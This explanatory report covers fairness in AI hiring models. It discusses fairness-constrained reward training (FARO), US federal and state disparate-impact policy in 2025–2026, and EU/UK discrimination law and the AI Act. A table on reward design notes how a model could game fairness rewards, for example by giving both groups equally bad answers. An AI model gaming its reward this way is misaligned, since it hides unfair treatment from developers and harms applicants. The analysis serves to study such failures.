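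Instead of correcting the language model's answers, a developer can try to make the reward model fair. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, present a method called FARO that adds fairness constraints to the reward model's training:

minimise: error in predicting preferences + λ × violation of the fairness constraint

The weight λ increases while the model violates the constraint, so ignoring it becomes more costly.

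The constraints share their names with familiar fairness measures but apply to something different. FARO's version of demographic parity requires the reward model to agree equally well with human preferences across groups. If the model gives the answer people preferred an average probability of 80% in group A and 70% in group B, the parity gap is 10 percentage points. Closing that gap would make the reward model represent both groups' preferences equally well, but a screening model trained with it could still select the groups at different rates.

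FARO's "counterfactual fairness" constraint requires equal agreement across groups among people who share another trait that the developer allows to matter, such as age. It is not a swap test either, because the method never changes anyone's race or gender to see whether the score changes.

Choi and colleagues first compared the constraints on employment data from a US census survey:

| | No constraint | Parity constraint | Equalized-odds constraint | "Counterfactual" constraint |
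|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | .037 | .007 | .012 | .018 |
| Equalized-odds gap | .112 | .111 | .073 | .105 |
| Gap within levels of the permitted trait | .062 | .047 | .067 | .042 |

Each constraint worked best on its own measure. The parity constraint nearly eliminated the parity gap but left the equalized-odds gap almost unchanged, so a developer who reported only parity would have missed the second gap. But the equalized-odds results varied a lot between runs, so even the improvement from .112 to .073 could be due to chance. None of the constraints reduced accuracy.

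The researchers then trained reward models for three small language models, using human preference data that includes information about the people who gave it. In tests, the reward models chose between existing answers to ambiguous questions from BBQ. The parity constraint reduced the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 from 14.73 to 6.81, with smaller reductions for the other two. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a language model trained with the fairer reward will be at least as fair as one trained without the constraint, apart from a small error. This does not guarantee equal treatment or equal selection rates, because the proof uses their own measures of fairness.

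### What the rewards need and how they can fail

| Reward | Data it needs | What one conversation can show | How a model could score well but remain unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between paired prompts | Prompt pairs and a judgement about whether the difference matters | Whether the answer changes, if the developer reruns the prompt with the attribute changed | Give both groups equally bad answers, or different advice that scores the same |
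| A target mix of answers | A target and a way to sort answers into categories | The category of one answer, but not the overall shares | Reach the target by choosing the wrong people or adding stereotypes |
| Parity in the reward model | Human preferences labelled by group | Whether the reward model agrees with one person's preference | Agree less with the group it used to represent better |

Consistency is the easiest to train for, because a developer can invent the prompt pairs and doesn't need to know any real user's race or gender. Someone still has to decide which pairs should get equivalent responses, and a wrong label trains the wrong behaviour. Training for parity in the reward model requires personal information about the people who supply preferences, and small groups may provide too few examples for a reliable estimate.

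Selection rates require the most data: a realistic pool of applicants, each applicant's group and, ideally, evidence of who could do the job. The employer may have some of this, but the developer often won't, especially before release. A developer could train on invented applicants, but the selection rates would then depend on how the developer had distributed qualifications between the groups.

Even a well-designed consistency reward can miss a stereotype. If the reward model gives early childhood and engineering projects equal scores as answers to OpenAI's "ECE" request, the average scores match and the penalty is zero. The same could happen with equally polished answers that recommend different salaries. A grader can catch these differences only by comparing what the two answers recommend. This takes more work than comparing two scores, but a developer could do it for a sample of prompts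 during training and factor any failures into the reward.

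## What US federal and state regulators expect

By the end of 2026, federal agencies had largely stopped pursuing companies over unequal outcomes and concentrated on unequal treatment, though several states still pursue both. Congress has not changed Title VII, so an employer whose screening model passes 40% of group A and 24% of group B may still lose a lawsuit by a rejected applicant, even if it hears nothing from the EEOC.

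### Executive Order 14281

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) lists its main instructions:

- All agencies must give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules.
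- The Attorney General must repeal or amend such rules under Title VI, the statute on federally funded programmes.
- The administration must review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on disparate impact, and take appropriate action.

The order also directs the Attorney General to assess whether federal law overrides state laws on the subject, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, objects that agencies are being pushed to ask courts to lift court orders the agencies have already won.

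President Trump's stated reason is that disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That describes Title VII poorly, because proving a gap is only the first step and, as Selmi found, plaintiffs usually lose. The order also argues that fear of liability pushes employers towards racial balancing. This argument has more support, since New Haven discarded a job-related exam because it feared liability.

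American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither a president nor an agency can repeal a law passed by Congress. Disparate impact has been in the text of Title VII since 1991. The order works by stopping the government from investigating and suing over disparate impact.

### The EEOC

On September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close their disparate impact investigations by the end of the month. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that people whose charges relied only on disparate impact received right-to-sue letters, which workers normally need before they can sue under Title VII. One of them sued the agency for dropping her charge. The EEOC also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists who had worked on such cases.

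A rejected applicant with a right-to-sue letter can still sue, but without the benefit of a free EEOC investigation. This matters a great deal when a model makes the decision, because the applicant sees only their own result, whereas the EEOC can demand the employer's records on everyone who applied. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have spent years trying to get comparable data.

On June 4, 2026, the EEOC adopted a National Enforcement Plan for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. Mayer Brown's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities* (2026) explains that the plan guides investigations, lawsuits and advice to employers but cannot amend the statutes. The agency prioritizes intentional discrimination because such cases "inherently are more egregious" than unintentional disparities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised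 National Enforcement Plan*.

That may be true of the wrong done to one person, but it is less convincing as a guide to how an agency should allocate its time. A flawed score in widely used software could exclude far more qualified people than one prejudiced manager could.

Under the plan, some attempts to balance outcomes also carry more legal risk. Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* lists targets including race- or sex-based quotas, pay tied to demographic goals, and diverse slate requirements (rules that a shortlist must include members of particular groups). If an employer told its screening model to reserve 40% of the shortlist for group B, the EEOC would be more likely to investigate that instruction than the gap between groups it was meant to close.

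### The 1978 selection guidelines and the data behind them

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two separate proposals:

1. **The interpretive guidelines** tell employers how to show that a test with unequal results is related to the job. In its summer agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.
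2. **The record-keeping rules** require employers to keep validation documents and records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC must invite public comments before it can repeal these.

Agencies often miss such projected dates. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review before publication. The three other agencies that issued the Guidelines in 1978 can still apply them.

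If the Guidelines were withdrawn, employers would keep the business necessity defence, which is in the statute, but lose an officially approved method of proving it. Instead of pointing to federal standards for its validation study, an employer would have to persuade a judge that its own method was sound. National Law Review considers it an open question whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' principles. They probably will to some extent, because judges still have to decide whether a score predicts performance, and the Guidelines reflect decades of research on how to find out.

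The record-keeping proposal may matter more for screening models, because nobody can calculate selection rates such as 40% and 24% without knowing applicants' race and sex. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end its EEO-1 report and the related reports for other kinds of employer. Private employers with at least 100 workers use the EEO-1 to report their staff by job category, sex, race and national origin. The agency estimated in 2023 that this reporting took 5.2 million hours a year and cost about $273 million.

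That is a substantial cost, and the EEO-1 counts employees, so it can't show how a model treated applicants. But the report can help investigators notice an employer whose workforce looks very different from its competitors'. Seyfarth notes that the Commission's two-to-one vote only began the repeal process, so employers still have to report for now.

The EEOC has continued to withdraw guidance since then. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 advice on how employers should treat applicants' criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An employer whose model rejects everyone with a conviction is now less likely to face a federal investigation, but could still lose in court if the rule disproportionately excludes one group and has little to do with the job.

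In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that this is the wrong time to retreat. She says that under the Civil Rights Act, a scoring model is judged like any other screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires. An employer should want to know whether it does, even if no regulator asks.

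### The FTC's case against judging outcomes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and enforces some lending laws. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it would no longer bring any disparate impact claims. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* explains why in detail.

The FTC had brought these claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention discrimination. To decide whether a practice is unfair under Section 5, the FTC weighs its harm to consumers against its benefits. Gillis and colleagues tried to turn this standard into technical criteria for lending algorithms.

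A majority of commissioners first used Section 5 in this way in October 2022, in a settlement with a car dealer whose Black and Latino customers had allegedly paid more. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, had argued in 2020 that the agency should use its unfairness power against discriminatory algorithms because direct evidence of intent is hard to find. No court ever ruled on the theory in an FTC case. In August 2024 the agency included the claim in a settlement with one dealer, but the next day left it out of a nearly identical complaint against a dealer that had refused to settle.

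The FTC now argues that Section 5 lacks the basic parts of a discrimination law. It names no sector, lists no protected groups and sets no standard for justifying an unequal result. This is a strong argument, because under Title VII an employer can defend a hiring test by showing that the job requires it. The commissioners who brought the 2022 case treated the price gap itself as the unfair practice, and it is hard to see how a gap could have benefits of its own.

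The FTC's broader claim, that disparate impact serves no useful purpose, is weaker. The FTC argues that disparate treatment law already covers intentional discrimination and that judges have long experience of recognizing false excuses. This reasoning holds when a manager is hiding a motive, but not when a language model has learned a bias that nobody intended.

The statement also criticises the statistics used in these cases. When a lender has no record of its customers' race, investigators often estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The FTC says critics have found high error rates for racial minorities, which is a fair reason for caution. The statement then lists the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test among other "suspect methodologies". The four-fifths rule doesn't account for chance, but Fisher's exact test is a standard way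 to check whether chance could explain a gap in a small sample. The test can't show what caused the gap.

The agency will continue to bring disparate treatment cases against lenders. Its statement does not override state law, and the FTC warns that complying with another law won't necessarily protect a company from action under the FTC Act. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the campaign group Free Press interprets a separate proposal as pressure on AI companies not to correct algorithmic bias.

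### Credit, housing and federally funded programmes

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) moved against disparate impact in lending before the FTC did. On April 22, 2026, it issued a final rule that removed the "effects test", the old regulatory term for disparate impact, from its credit regulation. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* explains that the rule also restricts for-profit lenders' special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit on terms designed for groups that have had trouble obtaining it. The rule took effect on July 21, according to PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal regulations.

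In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) agreed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. It accepted that an unequal result may sometimes suggest intent, but the result alone does not create liability. The FTC acknowledges that some courts have read the Act to cover unintentional discrimination too. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower can still argue for that reading, with an uncertain chance of success.

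Plaintiffs have a stronger position in housing, because the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the details to the courts. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists HUD among the agencies that have rejected or stepped back from such claims. A tenant can still sue a company whose screening software disproportionately excludes one group without justification.

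The departments of Justice, Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and the Interior have rescinded their Title VI disparate impact rules for the programmes they fund, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Private plaintiffs lose little directly, because the Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could enforce those rules. But once a department repeals its rule, nobody can enforce it.

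| Area | Federal agencies | Private disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The EEOC has stopped investigating | Available under Title VII |
| Housing | HUD has stepped back | Available under the Fair Housing Act |
| Credit | The CFPB and FTC say the law does not allow them | Disputed |
| Federally funded programmes | Several departments have repealed their rules | Unavailable under Title VI since 2001 |

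Ogletree Deakins warns employers against discarding their data. The figures that once supported a disparate impact claim can also be evidence of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC does pursue.

### What the "woke AI" rules ask of a model

The federal government also has rules for the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits agencies to models that follow two principles:

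- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

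The order's examples of models that went wrong include one that changed the race or sex of popes and other historical figures, as Google's Gemini did, and one that refused to create images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. The second model failed a swap test, and a developer committed to equal treatment would want to fix it whatever they thought of the order.

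Outcome balancing is harder to reconcile with the rules, because the order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Suppose a developer uses a distribution-matching reward so that half the doctors in a model's stories are women. No historical fact determines the sex of an invented doctor, so this doesn't obviously conflict with truth-seeking. But an agency could call a hidden 50% target an ideological judgement. The developer would have a better defence if it published the target and let users change it. Matching the actual share of women among doctors would be easier to present as accurate, but the developer would still be adjusting outputs to reach a demographic target.

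In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued guidance on what they should obtain from vendors. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more, such as training details and test results, but should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and does not correct the problem in a reasonable time may have to pay for the removal of its model.

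None of this sets a numerical test, so a lot depends on how each agency interprets the two principles. A federal agency that used the screening model could still ask for selection rates by group, since those are facts about the model's performance. Adding points to group B's scores would be a clear violation. It would also face strict scrutiny under the Constitution, because a public body would be treating the groups unequally.

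The order applies only to government purchases, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The order can still affect other users, because a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies the government than to maintain two.

### *xAI v. Weiser* and Colorado's two laws

In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, which included both unequal treatment and unequal outcomes in its definition of discrimination. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as the use of an AI system resulting in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of a protected trait. Developers and deployers of systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination of this kind. They also had to assess their systems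 and disclose information about them.

One exception to the definition allowed a company to test its own system for discrimination. Another covered systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An employer could therefore have used AI to find more potential applicants from group B and invite them to apply.

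The legislature postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the law. xAI mainly argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. It said that a model's answers are expression, and that a state that makes a developer change them to avoid a disparate impact is forcing the developer to adopt the state's opinions about fairness.

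The claim is more persuasive for some uses than for others. If Colorado had told xAI how Grok must discuss affirmative action, the state would have been regulating speech. A score that decides who gets an interview is closer to conduct, even though a language model produces it in words. The Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. This distinction is difficult for a developer to apply because the same model does both jobs, and retraining it to screen résumés differently might also change what it says in conversation.

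On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was moving to join the case on xAI's side, with a different argument based on equal protection. It argued that Colorado's requirement to prevent unintentional disparate impacts pushed companies to make decisions by race and sex, and that the state's exemption for some efforts to promote diversity allowed discrimination in one direction.

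The first part would threaten far more than one state's AI law, because disparate impact duties have existed in employment since *Griggs*. The Supreme Court has limited them but never held them unconstitutional. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" differences, which suggests a justified difference would not have counted.

The second part depends on how broadly one reads the exemption. The text covered only expanding a pool, so a model that chose between existing applicants by race would have fallen outside it, although the department described the exemption as a "carveout for discriminatory algorithms". Some outreach could still be discriminatory, for instance if a company showed a job ad to one race and hid it from another. The exemption would then have protected the company only from Colorado's AI law, and Title VII would still have applied to the ad.

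Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, added that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". A strict parity requirement could do that, for example by making a lender report equal risks for groups that default at different rates. A requirement to take reasonable care would not necessarily make results less accurate. In the earlier comparison of two hiring models, the one with the smaller gap made the same number of mistakes as the other.

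Colorado has since replaced the 2024 law with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when an automated system is used in an important decision about them, explaining unfavourable results, and letting them correct errors and request human review. It drops the general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. A member of group B could learn more about why the model rejected her, but would need Colorado's older civil rights law or Title VII to challenge the gap itself.

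Colorado's new AI law removed the duty that xAI and the Justice Department were challenging, and courts don't normally rule on a law that a state has repealed. Challengers can still make the constitutional argument against other states, several of which have kept disparate impact duties that the new law leaves out.

### What California, New Jersey and Illinois require

The California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated hiring systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination, including disparate impact, to any computational process that makes or helps make an employment decision. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, which could cover the screening model's use of postcodes. They treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent. Employers must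 keep the relevant data for four years.

The regulations give employers a reason to test for bias. In a discrimination case, anti-bias testing or the lack of it is relevant evidence, and a court can consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded. National Law Review advises employers to analyse their data through lawyers so that the results stay confidential, but a company generally can't rely on a good test result in court while using legal privilege to hide the bad ones.

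In January 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights said in guidance that the state's Law Against Discrimination covers algorithms. An employer can be liable for a tool that another company designed, even if the employer doesn't understand how it works. In December 2025 the state adopted detailed rules on disparate impact. An employer must show that a practice with an unequal effect is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and it can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. This test is much stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's proposed reading of business necessity under federal law.

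An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI that "has the effect" of subjecting workers to discrimination because of a protected trait in hiring, promotion, discipline and other decisions. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. The law specifically forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. If zip codes account for 6 of the 16 points in the screening model's gap, the employer would find those points hardest to defend in Illinois.

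New York City requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor examine it every year and to post a summary of the results. The summary must include the ratios used in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example would have to publish its ratio of 0.60, which an applicant's lawyer could use as a starting point for a claim.

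These differences make it hard for an employer that recruits across the country to use a single national policy. National Law Review expects the strictest jurisdiction's rules to become the practical minimum. In most cases, following those rules need not conflict with what the EEOC wants, because an employer can satisfy both by dropping a weak criterion, such as postcode, for all applicants. A conflict arises when the remaining gap between groups comes from a criterion the job requires. A state may still ask whether an alternative would narrow the gap, while the EEOC may ask whether the employer chose that alternative because of race.

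### One hiring model under different regulators

Suppose the screening model gives matching applications the same score whatever the name, and 10 points of its 16-point gap come from experience and 6 from postcodes. The table shows what each regulator would examine in January 2027 if the employer recruited in its jurisdiction.

| Regulator | Test | Likely result for this employer |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | Did anyone intend to treat people differently by race or sex? | Little interest in the gap, but a possible investigation if the employer reserves places for group B |
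| FTC | Did the vendor deceive its customers? | No action over the gap, though a false claim that the model is free of bias would be risky |
| Federal agency buying the model | Does the model follow the truth-seeking and neutrality principles? | Requests for documentation, with no required selection rate |
| California Civil Rights Department | Is there unequal treatment or an unjustified disparate impact, including through proxies? | Scrutiny of postcodes and of the employer's own testing |
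| New Jersey Division on Civil Rights | Is the practice necessary, and would an alternative narrow the gap? | A need to justify both experience and postcodes, even if it bought the model |
| Illinois Department of Human Rights | Does the AI have a discriminatory effect or use zip codes as a proxy? | A serious problem with postcodes, and a duty to notify applicants |
| Colorado attorney general, under SB 26-189 | Did the employer give the required notices, explanations and opportunity for review? | No test of the gap under this law |
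| New York City | Has an independent auditor calculated and published the ratios? | Publication of a ratio of 0.60, with no automatic penalty |

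## What EU and UK law expect

An employer that uses a screening model in Paris or London can face claims of direct or indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. These resemble disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law, but direct discrimination requires no intent, and an employer has to prove more to justify an indirect effect. The UK kept both concepts in its Equality Act 2010 when it left the EU.

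### Direct discrimination without intent

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool. Mr James had to pay 75p while his wife swam free, because the council waived the charge for people of pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The Court of Appeal found no discrimination because it focused on the council's reason for the policy, which was to help pensioners and not to disadvantage men.

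The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed by three votes to two. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* explains that the only question was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and that the council's motive and intention were irrelevant. He won because a woman of 61 would not have had to pay to swim.

This is close to *Bostock*'s but-for test but does not require proof of intent. A British applicant whose score falls because of her sex would not have to prove that anyone chose the model's bias or knew about it.

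An employer can rarely justify direct discrimination. The main exception is a genuine occupational requirement, such as casting a woman to play a female character. The law treats age more leniently, and an employer may defend an age rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

### Accurate averages in insurance

Accurate statistics are not a general defence either. JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) reports that a 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but allowed member states to exempt insurers where accurate data showed that sex was "a determining factor in the assessment of risk". According to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), two individuals and a consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged Belgium's use of the exemption.

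The European Court of Justice struck down the exemption from unisex pricing in 2011, with effect from December 21, 2012. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the Court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits sex discrimination. The directive sought equality through unisex prices, and an exemption with no end date would have worked against that aim.

Like *Manhart*, the US pension case, *Test-Achats* put equal treatment ahead of actuarial accuracy, but it applied to insurance that people buy for themselves, not only to workplace benefits. The Court did not find that the insurers' figures were wrong.

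The ruling did not require equal outcomes. The European Commission accepted in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) that insurers could still use factors that correlate with sex if those factors affect risk in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, so men may still pay more on average.

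### Justifying unequal outcomes

Kelly-Lyth (2023) explains in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* how an employer would defend a hiring model against an indirect discrimination claim. The employer needs a legitimate aim, and saving money is unlikely to be enough. The model must be a suitable way to achieve that aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no available option discriminates less and that the model strikes an acceptable balance between the employer's interests and the applicants'.

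| | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Does unequal treatment require intent? | Usually | No |
| What justifies an unequal outcome? | Business necessity | A proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
| Who deals with less discriminatory alternatives? | Normally the applicant, who must identify one | The employer, as part of proving necessity |

The last row matters most for screening models, because a rejected applicant can seldom search for an alternative.

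Some scholars think employers will pass this test easily. Kelly-Lyth cites Philipp Hacker, who argues that an accurate model will usually predict better than any human alternative. She responds with the example of a model that favours applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because employees with these traits tend to be promoted at the company. If the company's managers favour men, the model is accurately predicting their bias. She argues that courts should make employers explain why such features matter, though she accepts that existing cases may not require this. Hacker's comparison also leaves out other models the employer could have used, which may be better than the one it chose.

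In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil service promotion test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody knew. The Court held that the claimants had to prove that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did. This rule would help an applicant challenging a model whose workings nobody fully understands.

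European courts have also found indirect discrimination without statistics. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) describes *Schnorbus*, a case about a German state that gave priority to job applicants who had done military service. The European Court of Justice considered the disadvantage to women obvious because only men had to serve, but it accepted the rule as compensation for the time those men had lost. Helen Feeney's challenge to a similar preference in Massachusetts failed because she couldn't prove a discriminatory purpose, whereas the German state had to justify its rule.

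Treating everyone's conduct identically can be unlawful. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the ranking system that the delivery company Deliveroo used to decide which riders could choose their shifts first. Riders lost points for missing a shift, whether they were on strike, ill or just didn't turn up. *Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm* notes that the company did protect riders' scores after accidents at work or technical failures. The court concluded that Deliveroo had chosen to ignore other reasons for absence, rather than being technically unable to consider them.

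Claimants in Europe also struggle to get data, and the European Court of Justice has held that a rejected applicant has no automatic right to see other candidates' files. But Wachter and colleagues explain that if an employer refuses to provide information, a court may count the refusal against the employer and require it to disprove discrimination. An employer that withheld information would therefore take a risk that Workday has so far avoided in its US case.

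### Whether a biased model discriminates directly

Most legal scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues expect direct discrimination to be rare, partly because the law already restricts the use of sensitive data and partly because models find new proxies. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) disputes this view, arguing that some bias in commonly used algorithms may be direct discrimination. The distinction matters because an employer generally can't justify direct discrimination, however well its model predicts performance.

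UK courts recognise two kinds of direct discrimination. In the first, the decision uses a criterion that is inseparable from the protected attribute, as pensionable age was from sex in *James*. In the second, the attribute influences the decision-maker's thinking, perhaps unconsciously. The second kind is hard to apply to a model, for much the same reason that US courts would struggle to decide whether a model has a motive.

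The first kind fits some models well. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Most female applicants had neither the word nor the colleges on their résumés, but that wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim. Refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination in EU law, even though most women who apply for jobs aren't pregnant.

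Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, divide proxy discrimination into two questions. Does a feature, or combination of features, track the protected attribute closely enough to stand in for it? If so, does the model use it? A postcode where people of many backgrounds live would probably not track ethnicity closely enough. A combination of postcode, school and surname might reveal an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly, and a court would then have to decide how close the match must be.

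Names are a difficult case. If changing only the name lowers an applicant's score, the but-for test points towards direct discrimination. But people of any race can have almost any name, so an employer could argue that the link between name and race is too weak. Adams-Prassl and colleagues have a strong case for direct discrimination when a model penalises the word "women's", but a weaker one when it relies on postcodes. Language models process names, clubs and colleges in ordinary text, so direct discrimination may be more common than Wachter and colleagues expected in 2020.

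### A statistic that leaves the decision to a judge

Wachter and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate European equality law, because courts decide case by case whom to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a gap is too large. They call this approach contextual equality and consider it a strength. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to bring an unfair dismissal claim in the UK. The European Court of Justice thought this gap too small to suggest discrimination, but set no threshold for other cases.

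Courts have also compared groups inconsistently. Some have asked only whether the protected group makes up most of the people a rule harms, a test that Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance. It works tolerably for men and women, who are about equally numerous, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a new rule harms 10 people from each group. The rule passes the test because Black employees are only half of those harmed, even though it harms all of the Black employees and only 10% of the white employees.

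Wachter and colleagues propose a different statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence. It exists when

D_R > A_R

Here *R* is a set of characteristics that applicants share, such as having relevant experience. Among applicants with those characteristics, D_R is the protected group's share of those rejected, and A_R is its share of those who pass.

In the running example, suppose 300 applicants in group A and 200 in group B have relevant experience. The model passes 60% of the experienced applicants in group A and 51% of those in group B. Among applicants without relevant experience, it passes 10% in group A and 6% in group B.

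| Applicants | Group B's share of those rejected | Group B's share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 380 of 680 (56%) | 120 of 320 (38%) |
| With experience | 98 of 218 (45%) | 102 of 282 (36%) |
| Without experience | 282 of 462 (61%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

Experience explains part of the gap, but at both levels of experience group B makes up a larger share of the rejections than of the successes. The employer would have to explain the remaining gap, which in this example is caused by the model's use of postcodes.

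If the employer also compared only applicants from the same postcode, the disparity would disappear, even though the postcodes caused it. The choice of characteristics in *R* therefore matters, and Wachter and colleagues leave it to the courts. They want developers to produce these figures routinely, as an early warning and as evidence, but not to decide what counts as illegal. The method needs no data on who could do the job, but each added characteristic makes the groups smaller, so chance affects the results more.

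### How far positive action may go

European law allows employers to favour an underrepresented group to a limited extent, a practice known as positive action. The European Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but in *Marschall* (1997) it allowed a preference that let employers consider each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that favoured less qualified candidates.

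UK law allows a similar tie-break. An employer may prefer a candidate from an underrepresented group who is "as qualified as" a rival, if this is proportionate and the employer doesn't do it automatically. In 2019, an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified and then favoured some because of their protected attributes. An employer would repeat that mistake if it treated all 320 applicants above its model's cut-off as equally qualified and then chose mainly from group B.

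A 2022 EU directive set a target for the underrepresented sex to hold at least 40% of non-executive seats, or 33% of all board seats, at large listed companies by June 30, 2026. A company that falls short must normally prefer a candidate of that sex over an equally qualified candidate of the other sex.

After *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023) and *Ames* (2025), a US employer would take a serious legal risk by copying even the tie-break. A developer that trained tie-breaks into a model for European customers would therefore have to switch them off for American ones. Adding points to every application from group B would be unlawful in the US, the EU and the UK.

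### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and supplements equality law. It classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Its main provision on bias, *Article 10* in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

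The Act requires neither counterfactual consistency nor outcome parity. Developers must document how they tested for potentially discriminatory impacts, but they can choose the measure. A model that passes 40% of group A and 24% of group B could comply, although a rejected applicant could still sue under equality law.

Technical standards might eventually make these duties more specific. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

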